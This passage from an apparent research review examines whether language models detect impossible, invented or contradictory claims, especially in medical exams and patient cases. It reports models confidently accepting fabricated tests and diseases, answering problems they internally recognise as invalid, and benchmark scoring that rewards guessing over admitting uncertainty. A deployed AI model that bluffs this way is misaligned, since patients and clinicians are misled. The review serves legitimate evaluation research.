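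Text is also an uneven record of how often things happen. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) gives the example that "a person breathing" is more plausible than "a person dying", but "a person dying" is more likely to appear in writing. People rarely write down what everybody takes for granted. Medical journals have the same bias, since they publish case reports about strange diseases and not about ordinary colds. This could help a model when it reads about a rare disease, which it may have seen in print many times, but it also means that nobody can infer how common an illness is from the probability of a sentence.

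### How people sort impossible events

Hu and colleagues studied whether and how people distinguish impossible events from inconceivable ones. They wrote 70 beginnings of event descriptions and gave each one four endings. For example, chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible and with yesterday inconceivable. One group of 149 people sorted the descriptions into these categories, with the inconceivable category labelled "nonsense". Another 50 people rated how likely each event was on an unmarked slider from 0 to 100.

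| Category | Sorted as the researchers intended | Average likelihood rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probable | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | 83% | 4.2 |

People mostly put impossible and inconceivable events into different categories but rated them almost equally likely, and the small difference was not statistically significant. They could not have told the two categories apart by how likely the events seemed, so they must have used other information, perhaps a sense that "yesterday" is the wrong kind of thing to chill a drink with, just as a word is the wrong kind of input for a program that computes square roots. Hu and colleagues consider this explanation the most consistent with their data but did not test it directly. People might also distinguish likelihoods near zero more finely than a slider can show.

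The rating of 45.6 matters more for medicine. Chilling a drink with snow is unusual, but anyone could do it in winter. A claim that a patient has a one-in-a-million disease is far closer to zero, so the gap between improbable and impossible is much wider in these sentences than the one a medical model has to detect. Even with this wider gap, people called 7% of the improbable events impossible and 12% of the impossible ones improbable.

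Hu and colleagues also measured how unexpected language models found each ending. For a beginning *p* and an ending *c*, they computed the surprisal, which is higher when the ending is less probable:

$$S(c \mid p) = -\log P(c \mid p)$$

The researchers averaged surprisal over the tokens of each ending so that long endings would not look unlikely just because of their length. For all five neural models, from the smallest GPT-2 of 2019 to Llama 3 70B of 2024, average surprisal was lowest for probable endings and rose through improbable, impossible and inconceivable ones, as expected. A simpler program that counted word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text did not separate the four categories, so the neural models had learned more than which phrases occur together.

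This result looks better for language models than the results on the guest and the medication, but the two studies used different tests. Average probabilities can be in the right order even when many individual pairs are not. Hu and colleagues also did not deliberately pair a well-fitting impossible word with a badly fitting possible one, the combination that caused the worst failures in the other study. Together, the studies suggest that sentence probability carries information about what is possible, but that other influences on it can easily be stronger.

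### Signals inside the model

A model calculates a sentence's probability through a series of layers. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. The activations might separate the possible from the impossible even where the final probabilities do not. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for this separation in 11 models with 124 million to 13 billion parameters.

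Their method needs pairs of sentences with known categories, which they took from Hu and colleagues. To find what distinguishes improbable from impossible, for example, they did the following:

1. They gave the model an improbable sentence, such as one about baking a cake in an air fryer, and its impossible partner, in which the cake is in a freezer.
2. At one layer, they recorded the activations for the full stop at the end of each sentence, by which point the model had processed all of it.
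3. They subtracted the impossible sentence's activations from the improbable one's.
4. They averaged these differences over all the pairs.

The result is a modal difference vector. ("Modal" is the philosophers' term for anything to do with possibility and necessity.) If $r_i^{+}$ and $r_i^{-}$ are the activations for the two sentences in pair *i*, and there are *n* pairs, the vector is

$$\bar{v} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_i^{+} - r_i^{-}\right)$$

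To classify a new pair, the researchers took the dot product of each sentence's activations with the vector and labeled the sentence with the larger result as the improbable one. They chose the layer by testing each one on pairs they had left out of the average.

This method can beat sentence probability because it averages across pairs of sentences. One pair differs in air fryers and freezers, another in snow and fire, and averaging tends to cancel out such particular differences. A difference that recurs in every pair, such as the one between improbable and impossible, remains. Sentence probability involves no such averaging, so it mixes possibility with word frequency, topic and everything else that makes text predictable.

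The comparison is a little unfair to sentence probability, because only the vectors benefit from labelled examples. But the researchers also used the same examples to select the best of a set of other directions, some random and some along which activations vary most in ordinary text. These did worse overall than the vectors. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors matched or beat sentence probability on every distinction that the new test sentences covered. Results were mixed in smaller models, where sentence probability was better at separating probable sentences from inconceivable ones.

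Lepori and colleagues also used sentences from the same source as the doctor and guest examples. Sentence probability again failed on the pairs with misleading relatedness, but the vectors separated them reliably. So the larger models contained the information needed to get these pairs right, even though their sentence probabilities didn't reflect it.

This is strong evidence that such models can detect that a medication cannot discover anything. It is much weaker evidence that they can separate impossible claims from improbable ones, because Lepori and colleagues class animacy violations as inconceivable rather than impossible. The guest and medication sentences therefore test improbable against inconceivable, which is a far easier distinction. The signal for inconceivable sentences appeared first, whether the researchers looked at larger models, later layers or later points in training.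 The distinctions between probable and impossible and between probable and improbable came next. The distinction between improbable and impossible, which matters most for a patient with a rare disease, came last. Hu and colleagues had found that this distinction also appeared late in a single model's surprisals during training.

One set of test sentences did contain new impossible events, including some from biology, such as a person about to be born with two wings. Lepori and colleagues used the vectors to predict what share of people would call each of these events possible. These are the predictions for someone staying awake, based on activations and sentence probabilities from Gemma 2 9B.

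| Time awake | Predicted from vectors | Predicted from sentence probability | People who said "possible" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 hours | 94% | 59% | 100% |
| 5 days | 67% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 years | 25% | 60% | 5% |

The vectors capture much of the difference between staying awake for five hours and for five years, while sentence probability captures almost none of it. But both were compared with people's opinions about what is possible. Nearly half the participants were wrong about staying awake for five days, which is possible, since a Californian teenager, Randy Gardner, stayed awake for about 11 days in the 1960s. A signal that matches what people believe is possible may also match their mistakes, and people are often mistaken about rare medical conditions.

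The researchers also tested whether the signals in the activations affect what a model writes, by adding the vectors to the activations of two models as they generated text. Llama 3.2 3B normally continued "Someone treated the wound using a" with phrases such as "topical antibiotic". With the vector for improbable events, it produced "homemade remedy", as hoped. With the vector for impossible events, it produced "Japanese" and "real-life", which are fragments rather than impossible treatments. The vectors clearly affected the output, but in this example the one for impossible events mostly made the sentence incoherent. The paper calls this evidence preliminary.

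Other work gives further reasons for caution in interpreting such signals. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) compared two directions in models' activations, one marking whether a conclusion follows from its premises and the other marking whether a statement is plausible. In two models, the cosine similarity between the directions was 0.48 to 0.64, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A signal that seems to track a contradiction may therefore partly track how believable the sentence sounds, a confusion that medical users would especially want to avoid. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) reports a signal that predicts whether a model will classify a sentence as coherent, but its author declines to call it a representation of impossibility without tests on new kinds of rules and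 in other models.

### When the signal is present but the model still answers

The main experiments so far measured probabilities or activations for single sentences, mostly in base models. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) compared the information in the activations of models trained to follow instructions with the models' answers. (This is Xiyang Hu, not the Jennifer Hu who led the work on people's judgments.) Their prompts were mathematical and programming problems that break a formal rule. One asks for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined because it requires dividing by zero, but models sometimes answered 0.

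Du and Hu paired each such problem with a similar one that had a valid answer. They removed from the activations the main patterns that the answerable problems shared, such as topic and format, and then found the average difference between the two kinds of problem, much as Lepori and colleagues did. They did this in 11 models with 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters, using activations from before the model began its answer. The single direction given by this difference correctly ranks a random impossible problem against a random answerable one about 94% of the time on average. Even the smallest model reached 88% on the mathematical problems.

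Developers train assistants to refuse harmful requests, and earlier research had found that a single direction in the activations largely controls this refusal. Du and Hu measured the cosine similarity between that direction and the one for impossible problems, and it averaged only 0.087. The signal that a problem has no answer therefore has almost no connection with the one that triggers refusals, which may explain why the models answer anyway. Their answers to impossible problems almost never contained standard refusals, although some pointed out in other words that a problem was invalid.

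Du and Hu conclude that the failure lies in routing, meaning the information exists but does not reliably reach the part of the calculation that decides whether to answer. They tested this by changing the activations of four models during generation. In Mistral 7B, a 2023 model, adding the signal to answerable problems raised the share it treated as invalid by 33 to 35 percentage points more than adding a random direction did. Subtracting the signal from impossible problems that the model had recognised as invalid raised the share it answered by 38 to 44 points. The other three models responded less consistently, and on mathematics Qwen3 14B did not respond properly to either adding or subtracting the signal.

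The routing explanation fits these results, but others are possible. Du and Hu measured two directions connected with declining to answer, and they acknowledge that there may be more. Another language model helped label the answers, and no person checked every label.

*Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* gives clearer evidence that the failure exists than of how common it is. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) gives a rough idea of how common it is for unanswerable questions in general. Its score, computed just before a model begins its reply, measures whether the model is leaning towards answering or abstaining, and it matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. On average, 27% of unanswerable questions had scores that leaned towards answering, ranging from 11% for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to 41% for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. The models' activations also separated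 answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance, so a detector that uses these activations directly might catch unanswerable questions that the model would otherwise answer.

### What carries over to medicine

Very little of this research is about medicine, and even the sentence about the cure is medical only in its vocabulary. Du and Hu's problems are the closest match to a medical contradiction, since an adrenal tumour that causes primary hypertension violates a definition much as the cotangent of −540° does. But medical definitions are less exact than mathematical ones, and often have exceptions or change over time.

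The finding about relatedness seems the most likely to carry over, because medical text also contains the combination that caused problems, impossible claims that sound relevant and true claims that link seemingly unrelated things. An impossible claim in a chart will usually be about the patient's organs, drugs or operations, so it will nearly always sound relevant, as "the spleen is normal" does after spleen surgery. A rare truth often connects things that people seldom mention together, such as tick bites and beef. Even an invented drug may sound relevant if its name has a familiar ending.

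It is harder to say whether the cue misleads an assistant as much as it misleads a base model. Kauf (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, found that training a model to follow instructions generally left its sentence probabilities about as sensitive to plausibility as before, and sometimes made them less so. The bias towards related words may well survive that training too. But an assistant can reason through a claim before it replies, instead of just choosing the more probable sentence, and a current one would almost certainly say, if asked, that medication cannot discover a cure. In Kauf's tests, asking the models simple questions gave less reliable results than measuring their sentence probabilities, but those models date from 2024 or earlier.

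The sentence experiments also don't include a patient's medical record. To catch the claim about the spleen, a model has to find an operation note that may be many pages earlier, connect it with the claim and detect the conflict. A small test of this could follow "Surgeons amputated his left foot last year" with either "Today the toes of that foot are itching" or "Today the toes of that foot are swelling". Itching is possible because many people still feel sensations in a lost limb, but swelling is impossible. Medical notes often mention swollen toes, so a model that relied on familiar phrases would tend to choose the wrong sentence. A few hundred pairs like this, checked by doctors and matched for word frequency, would measure the danger to patients better than any number of sentences about stamps.

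## Medical exam questions with no correct answer

Medical exam questions are closer to real use than pairs of sentences, because the model reads about a patient and gives an answer. But an ordinary multiple-choice question has the same limitation as a minimal pair, because one option is always right and the model can answer by ranking the options without deciding whether the best one is true. Researchers have therefore written exam questions in which every listed answer is wrong, a necessary fact is missing, or the subject does not exist.

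### What ordinary medical tests measure

The best-known set of questions is MedQA, which draws on the US medical licensing exam. Its English test set has 1,273 four-option questions, most of which describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis or a next step. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) ran 14 models on these questions in September 2026. Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna shared the top score of 94.7%, compared with 87% for human experts and a pass mark of 60%. Every model passed, including Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The study did not test any Claude, Gemini or GPT-6 model, so the best current score may be higher, though by at most 5.3 points.

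Models' scores on medical exams depend heavily on the answer options. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options from MedQA and two similar sets, average accuracy across 12 models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Part of this drop doesn't reflect the models' ability, because some exam questions make no sense without their options. For example, "Which of the following includes mortality rate in it?" has many right answers without a list. Still, every model lost at least 24 percentage points, and doctors don't get a list of options when they see patients.

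Models might also score well because they have memorised questions from MedQA, which has been on the internet for years. When shown only the answer options, the best models could reconstruct about a quarter of the questions, which suggests that they had seen some of them before. But most of each model's correct answers were to questions it could not reconstruct, so memorisation probably accounts for only a minority of its score.

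OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) uses 5,000 conversations about health instead of multiple-choice questions. For each conversation, doctors listed what a good reply should and should not do. A grading model checks the reply against the list and adds up the points. When HealthBench came out in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 60% and GPT-4o scored 32%. On a subset of 1,000 hard conversations, o3 scored 32%, and GPT-5 reached 46% that August. The lists can reward a model for asking for missing information or admitting uncertainty, which MedQA never does. But the total also depends on many other qualities, such as completeness and clear writing, so it doesn't measure how often a model accepts an impossible claim.

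### One question in five versions

Merenda, Gómez-Pérez and Rigau (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?*, reproduce a practice question that shows what the alterations do. A football hits a 22-year-old man in the face, and his lips and tongue swell. He has had similar symptoms before. He has no rash, his blood pressure is normal and his breath sounds are clear. The options for the most effective therapy are dexamethasone, diphenhydramine, epinephrine, fresh frozen plasma and tranexamic acid.

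The answer is fresh frozen plasma. Repeated swelling after minor injuries suggests hereditary angioedema, in which the body lacks a working form of a protein that plasma contains. Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, chose epinephrine, the standard treatment for a severe allergic reaction.

The altered versions in this table are invented, but most of them follow the designs of published tests.

| Version | Change | Best response | What it tests |
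| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | None | Fresh frozen plasma | Ranking the options |
| Missing answer | "None of the other answers" replaces fresh frozen plasma | "None of the other answers" | A false premise, that one of the listed treatments is right |
| Missing information | The question omits the football and the earlier episodes | "Cannot tell" | Awareness that a fact is missing |
| Invented entity | The man has an inflamed "glianorex" | Say that there is no such organ | An invented entity |
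| Contradiction | A later sentence says that he has never had any swelling before | Point out the conflict and ask him | An impossible claim |

Only the contradiction makes the question strictly impossible, because the two statements about his history cannot both be true. The contradiction also matters for his treatment, since the earlier episodes are the main reason to suspect hereditary angioedema. None of the tests in the rest of this section consists of questions like this.

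The missing-answer version is hard to write because the question asks for the "most effective" therapy, and once plasma is removed, another option becomes the most effective one listed. Doctors sometimes give tranexamic acid for hereditary angioedema, so a good candidate could defend that choice.

The version with missing information has a different problem, which is that answering "cannot tell" can be right in an exam but wrong in an emergency department. If a patient's tongue is swelling, the doctor would probably give epinephrine before being sure of the cause, because an untreated allergic reaction could close the airway within minutes.

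### Replacing the right answer

*Med-HALT* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2023) was the earliest large test of this kind. It took 18,866 questions from medical exams in India, Spain, Taiwan and the United States and replaced the correct option with "None of the above". GPT-3.5 chose the new option 27.6% of the time. Llama 2 70B did best, at 77.5%, but that figure is doubtful because the paper also reports a points score that the model could reach only by answering every question correctly.

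Pal and colleagues also gave the models 1,858 fake or nonsensical questions, some written by human experts and some by GPT-3.5. Falcon 40B handled 99.9% of them correctly and the base version of Llama 2 70B handled 97.3%, but the chat version of Llama 2 70B handled only 5.5%. They conclude that training models to follow instructions can make hallucination worse.

That may be true, but a model that rejected every question would also score 100% on a test made up of fakes. Falcon may have done something similar. In three other Med-HALT tests, which asked for the titles or links of medical papers, it scored exactly 40.46% each time, as though it gave the same stock reply to everything. A useful test has to mix fake questions with strange but genuine ones, so that a model loses points for rejecting genuine questions as well as for accepting fake ones.

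All these models are now obsolete, but the test designs are still in use. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) used Med-HALT to test newer models, and *CLINIC* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, includes its own fake and none-of-the-above questions, written by a language model.

A smaller study, *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), checked its questions more carefully. It replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers" in 100 MedQA questions, and a clinician then confirmed that the new option was correct in only 68 of them. If a similar share of Med-HALT's questions were faulty and nobody removed them, about 6,000 would have no clear answer.

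Bedi and colleagues gave six models both versions of the 68 questions and asked them to reason step by step.

| Model | Original | Right answer replaced | Fewer correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 6 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 26 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each lost between 18 and 25 correct answers, but the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which model lost how many. The two models specifically trained to reason before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, did best. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025.

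The paper argues that a model that truly reasoned would do equally well on both versions, because the medicine is the same. This asks too much. In the original, a model can be wrong about some of the bad options and still get the point, as long as it likes the right one better. In the altered version, it has to reject every remaining option. Suppose that a model recognises any given wrong option as wrong 90% of the time, independently of the others. With three wrong options, it would reject all of them in only

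$$0.9^3 \approx 73\%$$

of the questions. A large drop is therefore compatible with imperfect reasoning and does not show that a model merely matches patterns.

The drop still matters because when a patient or doctor makes an impossible claim, a model has to reject it without a true claim to compare it with. But the claims these models failed to reject were ordinary false ones, not impossible ones. For example, a treatment might exist but not suit the patient.

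### Questions about an invented gland

The Glianorex is an imaginary gland. In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) had a physician describe its anatomy, hormones and diseases, and then had GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each write a textbook about it. The two models also wrote 488 four-option questions in English based on the textbooks and translated them into French. None of the tested models could have studied the gland, so if the questions tested only medical knowledge, scores should have been near 25%.

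The models averaged 64%, and GPT-4o scored over 70% on the English questions. Two physicians who answered 100 of them without seeing the textbooks each scored 27%, about what they would get by guessing.

One published question shows how a model might do this. A man with mood swings, tremors and a family history of "Emotional Intensity Disease" works night shifts, gets little exercise and drinks alcohol. The right option includes an exercise plan, giving up alcohol and a strategy for his body clock, while two of the wrong options involve surgery or a transplant. A test-taker can work out the answer without knowing what the disease is. In a further experiment, DeepSeek-V3 scored 46.5% when it saw only the options. Its written reasoning included exam tactics, such as preferring a very specific answer when the others were generic.

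Models may also recognise how other models write correct answers. Griot and colleagues used two models to write the questions, partly to check for this. GPT-4o did about as well on Claude's questions as on GPT-4 Turbo's, so it is unlikely that a model relied on the habits of its own family, but the two question writers may share habits.

A model could score highly without believing that the gland exists, because the questions gave it no way to object. In one example, DeepSeek-V3 noted that the disease and the diagnostic test were fictional, so it would have to infer the answer from the wording of the question and general medical principles. The Glianorex test is therefore good evidence that models can pass medical exams without medical knowledge, but it provides almost no evidence about false acceptance.

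MetaMedQA, which some of the same researchers published in 2025, does let the model reject a question. It combines the MedQA test set with 100 Glianorex questions and gives every question six options, including one for no correct answer and one for "I don't know or cannot answer". The researchers also altered some MedQA questions so that the right answer was missing and marked others as malformed, for example because they lacked essential information. MetaMedQA's unanswerable questions therefore include both questions about invented entities and ordinary questions that lack a necessary fact. The original study tested 12 models and found that they often gave confident answers when no listed option was right.

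*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (May 2026) repeated the test on GPT-4.1-nano, a small 2025 model, and GPT-5.5, then one of OpenAI's strongest models.

| Measure | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average stated confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| Recognised that the right answer was missing | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Recognised that the question was unanswerable | 25.9% | 56.2% |

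This is a big improvement, but GPT-5.5 still missed about a third of the questions with no right option and nearly half of the unanswerable ones. Its stated confidence was also more informative. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 82% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-4.1-nano. But its confidence in wrong answers was still high on average, so a doctor could not rely on it to sound unsure when it was mistaken. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may do better.

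Merenda and colleagues tested several 2024 and 2025 models on 100 MetaMedQA questions matched to some of the hardest in MedQA. OpenAI's o3 scored 64%, compared with 78% on the MedQA versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 59% to 52% and GPT-4o from 45% to 32%. These scores combine altered and unaltered questions, and extra options make any question harder. The drops are consistent with the other results, but they can't show which kind of alteration caused them.

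### Why guessing pays

A model may choose a wrong option even when it has some sign that none is right, because the usual scoring rewards guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Most popular benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On a four-option question, a blind guess earns 0.25 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. A model that always guesses will therefore score higher than an equally knowledgeable one that admits when it doesn't know, and developers who want good scores will tend to train and select models that guess.

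The obvious remedy is to take away points for mistakes. If a wrong answer costs *c* points and the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

$$p - c(1 - p)$$

This is positive only when *p* > *c*/(1 + *c*). The table applies the formula to a model guessing among all four options and to one that has narrowed them down to two.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Blind guess among four | Guess between two | Answering pays if *p* is above |
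| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +0.25 | +0.50 | 0% |
| 0.25 | +0.06 | +0.38 | 20% |
| 1/3 | 0 | +0.33 | 25% |
| 1 | −0.50 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | −2.00 | −1.00 | 75% |

Med-HALT deducted 0.25 points for each wrong answer, which is too little to discourage guessing, since a blind guess among four options still gains 0.06 points on average. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the required confidence in a benchmark's instructions, such as "answer only if you are more than 75% confident", and setting the penalty to match. In medicine the right threshold would depend on the question, since a wrong dose of chemotherapy does more harm than a wrong guess about the cause of a mild rash.

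Results from another test show how much the choice of rule matters. *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical Versus Semantic Medical Knowledge* (Avnat, 2025) introduced EBMQA, a set of short questions generated from a database of medical studies, each with an "I do not know" option. On 22,000 questions about numbers, such as how often a disease causes a symptom, GPT-4 answered 96.4% and was right on 56.7% of those it answered. Claude 3 Opus answered 63.7% and was right on 61.3% of those it answered. Both models are from around the start of 2024.

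If wrong answers lose no points, GPT-4 wins easily, with 12,038 points to Claude's 8,583. If each wrong answer loses a full point, Claude wins by 3,161 to 2,861. Claude takes the lead once the penalty exceeds about 0.92 points. Plain accuracy over all the questions therefore favors GPT-4, which almost never admitted ignorance.

However, the questions Claude declined tended to be only slightly harder than those it answered. GPT-4 answered 7,348 of the questions that Claude declined and got 51.5% of them right, compared with 59.5% of the questions that both models answered. By declining so many, Claude may have given up many correct answers. Avnat also found no significant relationship, across groups of disorders, between how often a model answered and how accurate it was.

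EBMQA tests whether a model can identify gaps in its own knowledge. Every question has a correct answer, because the researchers deleted any for which "none of the answers are correct" would have been right, so the test contains no impossible claims. A model could be excellent at identifying gaps in its knowledge of rare statistics and still base an answer on a contradiction in a patient's record, because the contradiction would not prompt it to look anything up.

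Penalties also help only if the model's confidence is reasonably accurate. A model that assigns a 95% probability to a wrong treatment being correct will still answer when a mistake loses three points.

### Do these tests only measure exam habits?

A sceptic could say that the altered exams reveal little more than bad exam technique. Real exams nearly always include a correct option, and both students and models learn to rely on this. A model may pick the least bad option because the exam format seems to require a choice, and the same model might object if a patient asked the question in ordinary words.

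The best support for this comes from tests in which the format affected models more than the facts did. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, made four versions of questions from MedQA and AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions. In one version they added an option to abstain, in another they had GPT-4.1-mini remove information essential to the answer, in a third they did both, and they left the fourth unchanged. They measured a model's uncertainty by the number of options needed for a 90% chance of including the right one, based on the probabilities the model gave each option.

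Adding the option to abstain generally increased the models' uncertainty much more than removing essential information did. Models given the option abstained most when the information was missing, so they did respond to the gap. But a doctor's uncertainty should depend mainly on what is known about the patient, and hardly at all on whether "don't know" is an available answer. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement. However, an extra option can increase this measure of uncertainty simply by adding another possible answer. The models also had to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't explain what was missing.

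Another version of the objection is that models do worse after any change to a familiar question. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*, tested this with 512 MedQA cases that the models had to diagnose in their own words. They inserted irrelevant sentences, used the abbreviations found in clinical notes or rewrote the cases in a less formal style, none of which changed the correct diagnosis. The largest drop was 9.4 percentage points, for Llama 3.1 8B on cases with ten irrelevant sentences. Larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 lost relatively little.

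These drops are much smaller than most of those Bedi and colleagues found, where four of six models lost more than 26 points. The comparison is rough, since most of the models were different and one test used free text. But it suggests that the missing answer caused most of the loss and that unfamiliar wording was a minor factor. DeepSeek-R1 may be an exception, because it lost only 8.8 points when the correct answer was missing.

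Exam habits could also harm patients directly, because people often list options in their own questions. Someone with dengue fever might ask whether aspirin or ibuprofen is better for the pain. Both can make bleeding more likely, so the right answer is neither, and doctors usually recommend paracetamol. As in the missing-answer test, a model that has learned to choose the best option on the list would recommend one of the two drugs if that habit carries over to conversation.

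The altered exams most obviously lack a human comparison. Bedi and colleagues did not give their 68 questions to doctors, who have also spent years learning to expect one of the options to be right. If doctors lost 15 points when the right answer disappeared, DeepSeek-R1's loss of 8.8 would look good, but Llama 3.3 70B's loss of 38 would still look bad.

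## Cases and questions containing invented diseases, drugs and tests

Marking an exam question requires knowing the right answer, which can be hard in medicine, as Bedi and colleagues found when a clinician checked their altered questions. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking about something that does not exist. If they invent a blood test, any account a model gives of what it measures or what a high result means is wrong. The researchers know in advance that the right response is to say that the test doesn't seem to exist, or to ask what the writer meant.

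Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, used invented entities for this reason. They work in orthodontics, the branch of dentistry that straightens teeth, where experts often disagree. In one chatbot comparison they cite, the three orthodontists who set the standard had a kappa of only 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If a chatbot departed from that standard, it was hard to tell whether the chatbot or the standard was wrong.

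Cases and questions of this kind measure how often a model treats invented diseases, drugs or tests as real. They don't measure how often it accepts impossible claims, so a model could do well on them and still miss a contradiction in a patient's chart.

### One false detail in a patient's case

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 patient cases for *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* and had doctors check them. Each case contained one invented laboratory test, disease, or sign that a doctor might find on examination or on a scan. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives two examples, a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign".

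Six models responded to the cases under three conditions, which produced 5,400 replies. In one condition the models ran with their default settings. In another, the researchers added a line to the prompt warning that the information might be inaccurate. In the third, they set the temperature to zero. (Temperature controls how often a model picks a token other than the most likely one.)

According to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025), a reply failed if it endorsed the invented detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. It passed if it expressed uncertainty, flagged a possible error or didn't mention the detail. Passing replies that don't mention the detail is generous, because a doctor who reads a sensible assessment that leaves out serum neurostatin isn't warned that the chart contains a test that doesn't exist.

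| Models | Failed with default settings | Failed with the warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of all six | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% |
| Average of the other five | 69% | 48% |

The last row can be calculated from the other two if every model counts equally. GPT-4o did best. A distilled version of DeepSeek (a smaller model trained on a larger one's output) did worst, failing in more than 80% of cases by default. The warning cut GPT-4o's failures by more than half but the other models' by less than a third, so a hospital that relied on such a warning would need to test it on the model it uses.

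Setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference, which suggests that the failures were not due to chance in sampling. For many of these cases, the most likely reply accepted the invented detail. Models also failed slightly more often on short versions of the cases than on long versions with the same medical content, perhaps because a short case gives a model less real material to discuss instead.

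Every case contained an invented detail, so the test could not show whether the warning also made models reject real ones. For example, the "scimitar sign" is a real curved shadow on a chest X-ray, made by a vein from the lung that takes the wrong route, but it sounds no more believable than the invented "cardiac spiral sign". A model that rejected both would still have got a perfect score on this test, just as a model that rejected every question would have on Med-HALT's fake questions.

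The six models are now old. In a follow-up, *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. OwnYourAI's *New model, old risks*, a vendor's AI-generated summary of the follow-up, gives failure rates of 65% by default and 7.67% with a mitigating prompt. The summary is a weak source because AI-generated text can itself contain invented figures. But if the rates are right, GPT-5 failed more often than GPT-4o by default and far less often after a warning. That would mean it could detect most of the invented details but usually didn't act on this unless prompted, much as Du and Hu's models could detect an impossible problem and answer it anyway.

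Invented names also become less useful for testing once they are publicised. News reports have cited serum neurostatin as an example of a fake, so a model trained on those reports may recognise it without being any more careful about other invented names.

### Why 89.8% became 13.0%

Allaf and Ozcan put 100 questions about orthodontics to five models in May and June 2026. Fifty-five of the questions were genuine, 20 were openly about something invented, and 25 were realistic clinical questions with an invented detail, such as a non-existent brand of bracket in a list of real ones. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024 or 2025, and none could search the web.

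By the usual broad definition, 89.8% of the 500 replies contained a hallucination. Allaf and Ozcan then sorted the errors by what would happen if a clinician acted on them. A single reply could contain several kinds of error.

| What the reply contained | Replies | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any hallucination | 449 | 89.8% |
| An unverified reference, or a finding credited to the wrong source | 420 | 84.0% |
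| An invented device | 98 | 19.6% |
| An invented protocol, outdated advice or a wrong number | 65 | 13.0% |

They counted only the last group as clinically consequential, because those errors could change a patient's treatment. Most of the other hallucinations were references that a program could not verify in two databases of published research. In 78 replies, the only fault was that the program's request to a database had failed. Excluding those replies lowers the total to 74.2%.

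Counting references this way also affects how the models compare. Llama 3.3 gave 10.8 references per reply, and the program could not find 48.9% of them. Claude Opus 4.5 gave 3.0 per reply, and the program could not find 15.8%. As a result, all of Llama's replies contained a hallucination, compared with 73% of Claude's. The rates of clinically consequential errors were closer, at 16% for Llama and 10% for Claude, and the study was too small to establish that the difference was real. A hospital that chose a model by its overall hallucination rate would mostly be selecting for fewer references.

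The missing references still matter because the models had invented papers of their own, and a doctor who wanted to check the advice would have had no sources to read. In 69 replies that cited references, the program could verify none of the references. Allaf and Ozcan checked all 143 digital identifiers in those replies by hand, and none existed.

The 13.0% excludes invented devices, which Allaf and Ozcan put in a lower category because looking for a bracket that doesn't exist mostly wastes time. An orthodontist who planned a treatment around the bracket might consider the error more serious. Including invented devices raises the figure to 24.8%. No clinician outside the research team rated how serious the individual replies were.

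### How the scoring rules created a contrast

In the study, clinically consequential errors occurred in 60 of 225 replies to questions with an invented element (26.7%) and in 5 of 275 replies to questions without one (1.8%). Much of this difference comes from the scoring rules, so it is weaker evidence than it appears that false premises lead to dangerous answers.

Of the 65 consequential replies, 57 fell into the category for invented protocols. A reply could fall into that category only if the question itself contained an invented element, so a protocol that a model made up in answer to a genuine question would not have counted. Allaf and Ozcan acknowledge this and don't claim that models never invent protocols unprompted.

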